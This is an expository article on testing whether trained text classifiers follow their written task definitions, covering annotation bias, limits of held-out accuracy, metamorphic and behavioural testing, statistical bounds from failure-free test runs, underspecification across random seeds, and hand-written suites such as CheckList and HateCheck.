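# Testing whether a trained classifier follows its task definition

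## What it means for a classifier to match its definition

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into a fixed set of classes, such as "hate speech" and "not hate speech". Social media companies use classifiers to find posts that break their rules, and political scientists use them to count events such as protests in large collections of news reports. A written task definition, or specification, usually describes what belongs in each class and what does not. Engineers usually collect examples, pay people to label them, and fit a statistical model that reproduces the labels, rather than translating the definition into code. Because the model learns from the labels and not directly from the definition, the rule it applies may differ from the written one.

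Testing a classifier against its definition means finding out whether the two rules agree and, if not, on which inputs they part. (Econometricians use "specification test" for something else, a check of a statistical model's assumptions.)

### From the written rule to the running system

Suppose a team at a small social network wants to remove hate speech. Its definition covers any post that is abusive and targets a protected group, such as women or Muslims, or a person for belonging to one. It doesn't cover insults to professions, so a post calling all lawyers parasites is allowed. The work then goes through six stages, and the rule can change at each one.

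1. The definition may leave an aspect open (an aspect is one separable element that a definition can include, exclude or leave unmentioned), and later stages then settle it by accident.
2. The annotation guidelines turn the definition into instructions and examples for the people who label posts, and a badly chosen example can teach them a narrower or wider rule.
3. Sampling decides which posts anyone labels at all, and a search for suspicious keywords ties the topics of those keywords to the hateful class.
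4. During labelling, annotators misread posts, or put their own view in place of the guidelines.
5. In training, the model picks up whatever predicts the labels, whether or not the definition mentions it.
6. The deployment threshold is the score above which the system removes a post, and if only posts with slurs score that high, a ban on abuse shrinks to a ban on slurs.

Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) present *DEFVERIFY*, a procedure for comparing hate speech models with their datasets' definitions. They map the points where dataset creation can fail and warn that the resulting biases can accumulate in the model. One problem is that definitions can leave questions open. For example, whether "white men are trash" is hate speech depends on whether historically dominant groups can be targets, and many published definitions do not settle that. They also found inconsistent labels in one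 large corpus, where a comment calling men trash and disgusting was labelled "hate" but two others calling men trash were not. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) traces biases usually attributed to crowd workers back to the instructions that dataset creators gave them, though its evidence comes from datasets for general language understanding, not moderation.

A team can skip several stages by pasting its definition into a prompt for a large language model, but this doesn't solve the problem. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, point out that a model may pay little attention to the detailed definition and instead label according to the general notion of a protest it learned in pretraining.

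### Why held-out accuracy misses the change

The standard check is held-out accuracy. The team sets aside some of its labelled posts, trains the model on the rest, and counts how often the model's answers on the held-out posts are correct, meaning that they match the reference labels recorded in the dataset. But the same guidelines, search and annotators produced both portions, so a mistake made before the split affects both.

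Suppose 100 posts in a test set of 10,000 (1%) are insults to professions, which the definition explicitly excludes from hate. If the annotators follow the definition and mark all 100 as allowed, a model that flags all of them but labels the other 9,900 posts correctly scores 99%, despite getting every case of that exclusion wrong. If the annotators instead mislabel the 100 insults as hate, the same model scores 100%, while a model that follows the definition perfectly scores 99%. A team choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would then pick the model that violates the definition.

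A little notation separates the two cases. For a given post, let *D* be the label that the definition requires, *Y* the reference label and *f* the model's output. With two classes, the model departs from the definition when it disagrees with a sound label or agrees with a faulty one, which gives

P(f ≠ D) = P(f ≠ Y) + P(Y ≠ D) − 2 · P(f ≠ Y and Y ≠ D).

Held-out accuracy estimates only the first term on the right. If that term is zero, the last one is zero too, and the model departs from the definition exactly as often as the labels do. The missing quantity cannot be computed from the test set, so someone has to work out *D* from the definition.

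When the labels are sound, test accuracy can still mislead because it is an average over the sample. Insults to train drivers may make up 1% of the sample, but if drivers go on strike and these insults grow to a fifth of all posts, a model that gets only them wrong falls from 99% accuracy to 80% without any change to its parameters. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) note that in research on abusive language, training and test sets usually come from similar samples, while deployed systems encounter different topics and class proportions.

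Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) measured a case of this in *Detection of Abusive Language*. They studied a widely used dataset of about 16,000 tweets that Zeerak Talat and Dirk Hovy released in 2016. Abuse is rare on Twitter (one estimate puts it between 0.1% and 3% of tweets), so the dataset's creators had searched for words likely to accompany it. The search brought in many sexist remarks about women as football commentators, and as a result the words "football", "sport" and "commentator" appeared almost only in the dataset's abusive tweets. A simple classifier reached an F1 score of 80.5 out of 100 when tested on portions of the dataset it had not trained on. (F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are abusive with the share of abusive tweets that are flagged.) The researchers then ran the classifier on 500 additional tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged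 70% of them as abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets themselves, they found that at most 5% were.

A model could also do well by recognising one person's style, because a single account had written 99% of the racist tweets in the dataset. Wiegand and colleagues presumed this dataset to be the most biased of the six they examined, and they used a lightweight classifier that works from individual words, so the 70% figure is not typical. But a larger model would gain just as much from the football cue on the held-out tweets, because the cue does predict the label within that dataset.

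Their suggested remedy was to test on a dataset other than the one used for training. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) found that supervised hate speech classifiers lost up to 54 points of F1 when tested this way. They caution against attributing such a drop to the definition, since the datasets also differ in language, sampling and annotation practice. If the second dataset follows a different definition, some of the lost points come from cases the model labeled correctly under the definition used in its training data.

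### One word, several definitions

In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) compared how four research projects define "protest" in their codebooks, which set out categories and tell annotators how to assign them. ACE is a programme for extracting information from text, ACLED is a hand-coded dataset of political violence and protest, CAMEO is a scheme used in several machine-coded event datasets, and the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC) records protests in the United States.

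| | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour strikes | Included | Excluded, unless a demonstration accompanies them | A subclass of protest | Not coded, for lack of resources |
| Violence by protesters | Included (riots) | Excluded | A subclass of protest | Included |
| Number of people | "A large number" | Three or more | One is enough, by implication | No limit |
| Gathering in favour of a policy | Not mentioned | Excluded | Coded as diplomatic cooperation | Coded as a rally |

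A news sentence about angry youths smashing shop windows therefore gets different correct labels from different projects. The four projects serve different studies, and none is more accurate than the others. A classifier that followed ACLED exactly would be marked wrong on every strike in a test set labelled for CAMEO.

Definitions of hate speech also vary between datasets. The Dynamically Generated Hate Speech dataset excludes men, white people and heterosexuals as targets, while the Measuring Hate Speech corpus includes dominant groups. For HateXplain, another standard dataset, researchers disagree about what the definition is. Khurana and colleagues inferred one from its list of target groups, which includes men and "Caucasian", and concluded that attacks on dominant groups count. Paschalides and colleagues borrowed a definition from the older dataset that had supplied HateXplain's three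 classes, and that definition names no particular groups. Whether a model passes a test against HateXplain's definition could therefore depend on which reconstruction is used.

*Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (Korre, Muti and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey of how these definitions vary. It gathers 493 definitions from laws, platform policies, dictionaries, Wikipedia and research papers across more than 100 cultures, and records which components each one contains. It somewhat overstates the diversity. Platform policies make up 278 of the entries and are the same few texts in translation, and the annotators counted "harm" and "hurt" as separate components because the words have different roots. Researchers' casual borrowing of definitions seems more telling. Of 30 research papers, 17 took theirs from somewhere else. One team labelling Levantine Arabic tweets adopted a general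 academic definition that covers gender and sexual orientation, neither of which appears in the survey's definitions for Syria, Jordan and Israel.

However, *xList-Hate* (2026) compares the definitions of international organisations and platforms and finds that all of them converge on hostile content aimed at protected groups. This is compatible with the rest of the evidence, because most definitions will give a flagrant post the same label. A classifier can therefore handle flagrant posts well while following a definition other than its own on borderline ones.

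Halterman and Keith distinguish conceptualization errors, which are gaps in a definition, from operationalization errors, which are mistakes in applying it. They ran a simulation to show that fixing the second kind does not fix the first. In their simulated data, a peaceful protest raises an outcome by 1 unit and a violent event lowers it by 5. The complete codebook excludes violent events, but the incomplete one does not mention them, so both human experts and the model label them as protests. With the incomplete codebook, the estimated effect of protests stayed biased even as the model's labelling errors approached zero. Their published settings imply that violent events make up about a quarter of everything labelled a protest, and that the expected estimate is roughly −0.5 when the true effect is +1. They designed the simulation so that the missing aspect strongly affected the outcome,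 and a gap elsewhere in the codebook might do no harm. In either case, a researcher who checked only the agreement between model and experts would not detect the gap.

### Labels that enforce a rule and labels that record opinions

All this presumes that the annotators were trying to apply a rule, but often nobody told them to. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, annotators set their own opinions aside and apply the guidelines, which is what a company needs to enforce a content policy. In descriptive annotation, the researcher wants to collect the annotators' opinions, as a sociologist would when studying who finds what offensive.

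To show the difference, they split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 tweets. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" On average, any two of its members agreed on 73.9% of the tweets. The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and its agreement was 93.7%. A control group got the prescriptive question and a one-sentence definition but no guidelines, and its agreement was 72.5%. The three groups scored 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

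The control group's definition was reasonable (abusive, and aimed at a protected group or its members), but it produced no more agreement than asking people for their feelings. The researchers had deliberately picked tweets on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so agreement on ordinary posts would be higher in every group. Even so, a short definition accompanying a dataset is weak evidence that the labels follow it. Agreement between annotators doesn't establish that the labels are correct either, since twenty people can misread a guideline in the same way.

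Röttger and colleagues reviewed eleven datasets of abusive language and judged only two to be very closely aligned with the prescriptive approach. They could not clearly classify the Talat and Hovy dataset as prescriptive or descriptive. One of its criteria is whether a tweet supports a "problematic" hashtag, which leaves the annotator to decide what is problematic. With labels like these, a mismatch between model and definition may come more from the annotators' politics than from the training.

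*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) is a recent example of the prescriptive kind. Trained native speakers labelled tweets according to Twitter's own policy. They put abuse that targeted no protected group into a separate "offensive" class, because the policy did not prohibit it. The first author then reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had marked as hateful. This review catches posts wrongly marked as hateful, but not hateful posts that every annotator missed.

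### Construct validity

Social scientists have long worried about this sort of gap because much of what they study, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status, cannot be observed directly. They call such a thing a construct, and construct validity is how well a measurement captures the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought the idea to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness*. They argue that people in the field look mainly at how well a model predicts new data.

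Their clearest example comes from American hospitals, where models that select patients for extra care are supposed to find those with the greatest need, but many predict future costs instead. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with the same needs because they had less access to care, and only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black. Such a model can predict costs very accurately and still fail to identify the patients with the greatest need.

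Jacobs and Wallach break validity down into questions, several of which apply directly to classifiers. One is whether the measurement covers all relevant aspects of the construct. A hate speech model that ignores disability does not. Another is whether the measurement varies with something it should not. The model that reacted to "football" did, because it was partly measuring sport. They also ask whether a measurement agrees with other measurements of the same construct, but warn that agreement with an unvalidated measure gives a false sense of security. For example, scores that predict reoffending from arrest records will agree with other scores built on arrest records. Held-out accuracy has the same problem when the quality of the reference labels is unknown.

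Validity in this sense is a matter of degree, and it includes both whether the model matches the definition and whether the definition suits its purpose. A classifier that applied ACLED's definition without mistakes would still be the wrong tool for a historian of strikes.

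## Theory: what a finite set of tests can establish

A team can measure how often a classifier departs from its task definition only if the team knows which label the definition requires for each test input. Software engineers faced the same problem with ordinary programs in the 1970s. Their work, together with elementary statistics, shows the limits of what a team can conclude when its classifier passes every test.

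### The oracle problem

A software test runs a program on an input and checks the output. Engineers call the procedure that separates right outputs from wrong ones a test oracle, a term that dates to William Howden's work in 1978. A program that sorts numbers has a simple oracle, since a few lines of code can check that a list is in order. Many programs have no such oracle. In 1982, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker published the idea of "non-testable" programs, which people write "in order to determine the answer in the first place". Barr, Harman and colleagues quote her in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey that draws on 694 publications.

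Text classifiers belong to this group. If a simple program could decide whether a post was hate speech, the social network would use it instead of training a model. The oracle is therefore usually a person who reads the definition and then the post. People are slow, which keeps test sets small, and they make mistakes. An annotator who wrongly believes lawyers are a protected group will approve a model that removes insults to lawyers. The survey calls such an oracle unsound because it accepts a wrong output. An incomplete oracle rejects some correct outputs, and Barr and colleagues note that test oracles cannot in general avoid both faults.

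One old workaround is to have a second team write the same program independently and to investigate wherever the two programs' outputs differ. A second classifier takes little extra work, since the team only has to train again. But both models usually learn from the same labels, so they can make the same mistake, and comparing their outputs won't reveal it.

### Partial specifications and metamorphic relations

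A partial specification gives the right answer for some inputs and leaves the rest open. The social network's definition excludes insults to professions, so a tester can write "all lawyers are parasites" and "all plumbers are parasites" and know that the classifier must allow both, without deciding how to treat irony, quotation or other hard cases. This clause yields a labelled case for every profession, but clauses that are hard to turn into example sentences tend to go untested.

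A metamorphic relation is a required relation between a program's outputs on different inputs. Barr and colleagues illustrate it with the exponential function. A tester who doesn't know the value of e^0.3 can still check that the program's outputs for 0.3 and −0.3 multiply to 1. Researchers have also tested search engines by checking that a search for "A or B" returns at least as many pages as a search for A alone. In hate speech detection, a definition that protects women and Muslims equally implies that replacing "women" with "Muslims" in "all women are parasites" must not change the label. The tester can apply this swap to thousands of real, unlabelled posts, provided that the posts still mean the same sort of thing afterwards.

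When the two outputs differ, at least one of them is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. When they match, both may be wrong. A model that allows every post trivially satisfies all relations of this form. But any model that gives every post the same label fails a contrast pair such as "all women are parasites" and "all lawyers are parasites", because the definition requires the two posts to get different labels.

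The relation must also follow from the definition in use. Replacing "women" with "men" should not change the label under the Measuring Hate Speech corpus's definition, but it should under that of the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech dataset, which excludes men as targets. People mostly work out such relations by hand, and Barr and colleagues regard automating their discovery as the biggest challenge in the field. Some systems also produce different outputs for the same input on different runs, so testers have to run each input several times and compare the outputs statistically.

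In *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026) tried having a program learn the oracle instead, for AI agents that operate a computer. Their algorithm compares two to ten successful runs and treats a step as essential if every route through those runs includes it. After learning from three runs, it identified all 14 failures among 25 further runs of one artificial test scenario. But if a loading screen had appeared by chance in all three examples, the algorithm would have made it a requirement. An oracle that learns from examples can pick up the wrong rule just as a classifier can, so somebody has to check it against the definition too.

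### What a run without failures establishes

A single failed test proves that the model and the definition differ, as long as the required label is right. Passed tests support a weaker conclusion. Suppose that a tester draws *n* cases independently and at random from some population, and that the model mislabels a share *p* of that population. The chance that it passes all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

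(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the formula to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients, as a caution against reports of zero complications. A tester needs about 300 independent cases without a failure to lower the bound to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. On a network with a million posts a day, a 0.1% failure rate would mean a thousand wrong labels daily.

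Test cases are often far from independent. Many cases in hand-written suites such as HateCheck come from templates, sentences with a gap for a group name. Suppose a model passes all 140 cases in a suite of 20 templates with seven group names each. The formula gives 3/140, or 2.1%. But a model that labels "all women are parasites" correctly will probably also label "all Muslims are parasites" correctly, so seven cases from one template provide less information than seven unrelated ones.

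Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and they correct for it with the design effect. With *m* cases per template and a correlation *ρ* between the outcomes within a template, *n* cases are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. If the correlation is 0.5, the 140 cases are worth 140/(1 + 6 × 0.5) = 35, and the bound rises to 3/35, about 8.6%.

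| Correlation within a template | Equivalent independent cases | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 2.1% |
| 0.1 | 87.5 | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 35 | 8.6% |
| 1 | 20 | 15% |

The tester has to assume a value for the correlation, because a run without failures contains no variation from which to estimate it. Results from earlier models that failed some of the same cases would be a reasonable guide. The correction can also give a higher bound than necessary. Suppose that within each of ten templates all the cases pass or fail together, while the cases in the other ten templates are independent of one another. The average correlation is still 0.5, but there are 10 + 70 = 80 independent trials and the bound is about 3.7%. So 8.6% is a safe figure under the assumed correlation, but the best available bound could be much lower.

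The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A team that multiplied 8.6% by its daily volume to decide how many appeals staff to hire would probably hire too many. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen for safety may backfire when used in later calculations. It recommends Bayesian estimates that start from what people already know about the event. The choice of prior affects the estimate even when the prior is meant to express ignorance. After 140 independent successes, a uniform prior (every failure rate equally likely beforehand) gives an expected failure rate of 1/142, or 0.7%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about half that.

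### Cases that nobody sampled

Even the 8.6% figure applies only to a population that the tester sampled at random, and hand-written test sentences aren't a random sample of any population. The seven group names are the ones that came to mind or that the definition lists. The sentences are short, correctly spelled and unambiguous, while real posts contain typos, in-jokes and replies to content missing from the model's input. The failure rate on real posts could be well above 8.6%, or lower if the writer looked for hard cases. Correcting for correlation can't settle which, because the formula requires a known chance of selection for every post, and hand-written tests don't provide one.

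Sampling real posts would restore that starting point but require more labeling. If insults to professions make up 1% of posts, a tester has to label about 14,000 random posts to collect 140 of them. A keyword search finds them faster but misses those without the keywords. The result also holds only for the period the sample covers. If a team keeps adjusting its model until it passes a fixed suite, the 3/*n* formula no longer applies to that suite, because the team has selected the model for passing it.

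A hand-written suite can still reveal failures, and it can test rare clauses that a random sample would miss. But to infer from 140 passes that the model has learned the clause, the tester must assume that the model treats untested cases like the tested ones. An engineer can often justify such an assumption about ordinary software by reading the code, but it is much harder to justify for a trained network.

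### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models with about the same held-out accuracy. Training favours models that score well on data like the training data. Among those that score equally well, details such as the random seed make the choice. (The seed is a number that fixes the random parts of training, such as some starting values and the order of the examples.)

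Their simplest illustration is an epidemic. In a standard model, early infections grow at the rate *b* − 1/*L*, where *b* is the transmission rate and *L* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. Transmission of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does transmission of 0.45 with four infectious days. The two curves start out the same, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infectious in the first epidemic and 12% in the second. Hate speech data can be ambiguous in the same way. If every hateful post in a dataset contains a slur and no harmless post does, "contains a slur" and "attacks a protected group" fit the labels equally well.

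Their language experiment used BERT, then a standard language model from Google. They pretrained its large version five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on MNLI, a dataset in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main test set. The researchers then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which a common shortcut fails. The shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it repeats the other's words. The models' HANS scores differed far more, and their rank correlation with the standard scores was only 0.07, so choosing the model with the best standard score was almost no help in finding one that avoided the shortcut.

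The experiment extended *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, in which McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times. The resulting models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. One of the HANS tests measured whether the models recognized that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, the worst model scored 0% and the best scored 66.2%.

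D'Amour and colleagues separate underspecification from cases in which the wrong rule scores better on the held-out data than the right one. The football cue in Talat and Hovy's tweets is such a case. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) documents another in a widely used fake-news dataset. A pretrained model reached an F1 score of 0.9995 on validation articles and 0.2592 on test articles about topics kept out of training. Part of that drop came from a change in the proportion of fake articles. With the proportions matched, the pretrained model scored 0.69 and a much simpler linear model scored 0.94. Changing the random seed is unlikely to help when the shortcut scores better, but if the problem is underspecification, another run may produce a model that follows the right rule. Comparing runs with different seeds is therefore also useful for diagnosing which problem is present.

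Later work found the same instability in content moderation. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, fine-tuned a toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the seed, and kept the 35 models that performed about as well as a published reference model. For 34.2% of the test texts, at least two of the 35 gave opposite answers. Adding more models can only raise that percentage, because a text counts even if only one model disagrees with the rest. The average disagreement between two models, 8.3%, is a better guide to what happens when a company retrains once. Many of the texts were hard for this classifier, as the reference model's accuracy was below 70% on three of the four test sets. But difficulty for people doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because the models also disagreed on some texts that every human annotator had labelled the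 same way.

Some of the variation between training runs comes from which examples are in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a small paraphrase dataset. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation on the whole population behind the test set was only 0.21 points. Most of the apparent difference between its runs therefore came from the choice of test examples. For the larger model the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality.

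Scale may reduce the problem. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models trained with different seeds grew more alike again late in pretraining, while small ones never did. But they compared next-word predictions, and models that make similar ones may still classify a borderline post differently. In D'Amour and colleagues' image experiments, a large model pretrained on 300 million pictures still varied across fine-tuning runs. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on reduced-contrast ones.

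Combining models makes the result depend less on chance. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, averaged the predictions of several fine-tuned models and sent a case to a human reviewer when the average was close to the decision threshold or unstable under small changes to the input. In their main example, a paraphrase task, about 40% of wrong predictions went unreviewed with one model, 25% with three and 15% with a hundred. They note that models can agree on a wrong prediction.

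### How many queries an auditor needs

An outside auditor can often only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. If the system departs from its definition on a share *ε* of inputs, the auditor needs about 3/*ε* random queries for a 95% chance of finding at least one departure, which follows from rearranging the 3/*n* formula. At a departure rate of 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 queries, and a person has to work out the required label for each one. Measuring an error rate takes more queries than detecting that it isn't zero. To estimate a rate near 10% to within one percentage point either way, an auditor needs about 3,500 labelled queries (1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01²). Comparing groups of users takes that many for each group.

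An auditor who knows something about the system's structure can reduce these numbers by choosing queries to suit it. Barr and colleagues describe an algorithm, L*, that reconstructs an unknown machine from its answers to queries when the machine has a limited number of internal states. No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave identically. This result doesn't apply to a classifier for short posts, which has finitely many possible inputs and could in principle be tested on all of them, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10^40 strings of ten words. Without some assumption about structure, a model could pass any set of queries and still be wrong on every other input.

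The developer could also help with the audit, although it has an interest in the result. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff studied this arrangement in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021). In their setting, a "prover" has trained a model and may lie about its quality. A "verifier" has some labelled data and can question the prover. The verifier should accept if the model's error is close to the lowest that any rule in a given class can achieve, and should reject a bad model however the prover answers.

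They proved that for one class of rules, the verifier needs far fewer labelled examples than it would take to learn a good rule from scratch. For another, broad class, the prover must be able to request labels for inputs it chooses, but the verifier needs only random examples. They also constructed a class for which verification takes almost as many examples as learning, so the reduction does not hold in general. These are all simple mathematical classes, very different from language models. The verifier also assumes its own labels are correct, so any mistakes in them carry over into the proof.

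### What formal verification would need

Formal verification uses proof instead of sampling. Given a network and a mathematically stated property, a verifier tries to prove that the property holds for every input in some region, or to find a counterexample. A typical property of an image classifier is that changing the brightness of the pixels by less than 1% never alters the label. A proof of this property covers infinitely many images.

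The size of a network is one obstacle to verifying it. In a common design, each unit is either on or off for a given input. If the verifier can't determine the states of 50 units in advance, there are up to 2^50 possible combinations, about a million billion. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty as severe for today's large models.

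They list specification as a problem alongside scale. For task definitions, specification is the more basic problem because faster computers will not solve it. To prove that a model flags a post exactly when it is abusive and targets a protected group, the verifier needs a formula that is true of such posts and false of all others. Nobody has such a formula, and anyone who did could use it as the classifier. This is a stricter form of the oracle problem, because a proof needs the meaning of "abusive" for all posts in advance, while a human judge can apply the word to one post at a time.

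Some relations between outputs can be stated formally. For example, if each word in a ten-word post has five listed substitutes, there are 6^10 versions of the post, or about 60 million. A verifier might prove that all of them get the same label without running the model on each. People still have to judge whether the listed substitutes preserve the meaning that matters to the definition. A model that allows every post would also pass this check.

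Zheng and colleagues, writing about vehicles and drones, propose verifying the parts around the model instead. A monitor watches the learned controller and switches to a simpler, verified one when it detects unsafe behaviour. A social network could similarly prove that its software never suspends an account until a human reviewer has confirmed the decision. That guarantee would hold whatever the classifier outputs, but it would not bring the classifier's labels any closer to the definition.

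## Behavioural test suites written by hand

Even without proof that a classifier follows its definition, a tester can write inputs with known answers and see which ones it gets wrong. Researchers had written such tests for individual language tasks for years before *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned the practice into a general procedure called CheckList. CheckList takes the idea of behavioural testing from software engineering, where it means checking a program's outputs without looking at its code.

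### The CheckList grid

CheckList users fill in a grid. Each row is a capability the task requires, such as handling negation, typos, people's names or the order of events, and each column is one of three types of test. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated the types with sentiment analysis, which means deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral.

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known labels. The template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces "I didn't love the food" and many similar sentences, all of them negative.
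- An invariance test changes a detail that should not matter and requires the same output. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should not change its sentiment.
- A directional expectation test changes an input so that the output should move in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet must not make its score more positive.

In late 2019, Google's commercial sentiment service failed 76.4% of cases in the negation test, 20.8% in the location test and 34.6% in the added-insult test. Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic relations, so they could use unlabelled tweets.

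The tests found faults that held-out accuracy had missed. BERT, trained on film reviews, correctly classified 91.5% of the validation sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of test cases such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Presumably most negative film reviews contain other clues, so a model can label them correctly without identifying what the negation applies to.

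Every set of expected labels implies a definition, even if nobody has written one down. In CheckList, Ribeiro and colleagues label "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" as positive, which is right if sentiment means the writer's present opinion. A company counting past complaints might want a different label. BERT also failed 94.6% of simple neutral sentences, because its training data contained only positive and negative labels. The training data and the test used different definitions of sentiment, so improving the model's handling of English would not fix this failure. A team testing against a written definition needs rows for the definition's clauses, such as "insults to professions", as well as rows for linguistic skills. Ribeiro and colleagues do tell users to add task-specific capabilities.

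In a study of whether the grid helps, 18 people with experience in language processing had two hours to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Six got no guidance, six got the list of capabilities, and six got the list plus a tool for writing templates. The table gives the average per person.

| | No guidance | Capability list | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
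| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Tests that found a bug worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list. The templates multiplied the number of cases by about 40 but added less than one bug per person, and with groups of six that difference could be chance. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but a later rater who had written no tests reached nearly the same totals. The participants wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the study doesn't measure the value of the other two types.

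The researchers also spent five hours with the Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment service. The team already had its own benchmarks for negation and emojis, but it thought of about 30 new tests, implemented about 20 with the researchers' help, and found many bugs it had not known about.

### Why pairs expose keyword rules

Suppose a test set contains "women know nothing about football", which is hateful under the task definition, and a tester adds "women know everything about football", which is not. A model that relies only on words the two sentences share, such as "football", gives both the same label, so it gets exactly one right. On such pairs it scores 50% if the tester counts sentences and 0% if the tester counts pairs with both answers right. Flipping a coin for each sentence would get 25% of the pairs right on average.

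Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, edited test items from ten existing datasets by hand, just enough to change the correct answer. Each original item and its edited versions form a group. Their main measure, contrast consistency, is the share of groups in which the model gets every item right. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test set to 84.2% on the edited reviews, and its contrast consistency was 77.8%.

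A low consistency score does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. One model that judged whether sentences were true of photographs scored 76.4% on original items, 61.1% on edited ones and 30.1% on consistency. But the test's groups averaged about three items, and independent errors at those rates would produce a consistency score of about 28%.

They also tested a grammar parser on pairs of similar sentences. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". The parser had two reasonable choices for each sentence, so random guessing would get both members of a pair right 25% of the time. The parser did so only 17.3% of the time. It mostly based its choice on the words before the phrase, which are the same in both sentences.

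For four of the datasets, the researchers checked whether the edited items were harder by answering items that other team members had written. Their accuracy on film reviews hardly changed (94.3% on originals and 93.9% on edited ones), but on one reading comprehension dataset it fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so difficulty may explain part of the models' drop in accuracy there.

Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators write the edits, since they know best which distinctions it should capture. They also advise against looking at a model's answers while editing, because the items would then target that model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand took roughly a working week.

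### How HateCheck was built

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) combined the grid and the pairs in *HateCheck*, a test suite for hate speech classifiers. Like the social network in the earlier example, they counted only abuse of protected groups or their members as hate speech. Their protected characteristics include race, religion, disability, sex and sexual orientation, but not profession.

The team began by interviewing 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag people who quote a hateful post to criticise it. From the interviews and earlier research, the team drew up 59 candidate functionalities, each a kind of post that a model should label in a particular way. They kept 29, dropping those that required images, other languages or the surrounding conversation,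 and those, such as humour, on which interviewees or published work disagreed.

Eighteen of the 29 functionalities cover hateful posts, and the other 11 cover harmless posts that resemble them. Each harmless case is a small edit of a hateful one, such as changing "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants". The team wrote 460 templates and filled them with slurs or the names of seven protected groups, which produced 3,495 cases. They wrote another 406 cases individually.

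Five trained annotators then labelled each of the 3,901 cases. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label on all but 22. The team removed those 22 and every other case from the same templates, so that no protected group would end up with fewer cases than the rest. This removed 173 cases in total and left 3,728.

HateCheck includes only functionalities with a clear answer, so it covers only the parts of the definition of hate speech on which people agree. It can't test whether a classifier handles jokes about disabled people correctly, even though a moderation policy has to settle whether such jokes count as hate speech. But a test needs a known answer, and a company whose policy covers jokes can write its own cases.

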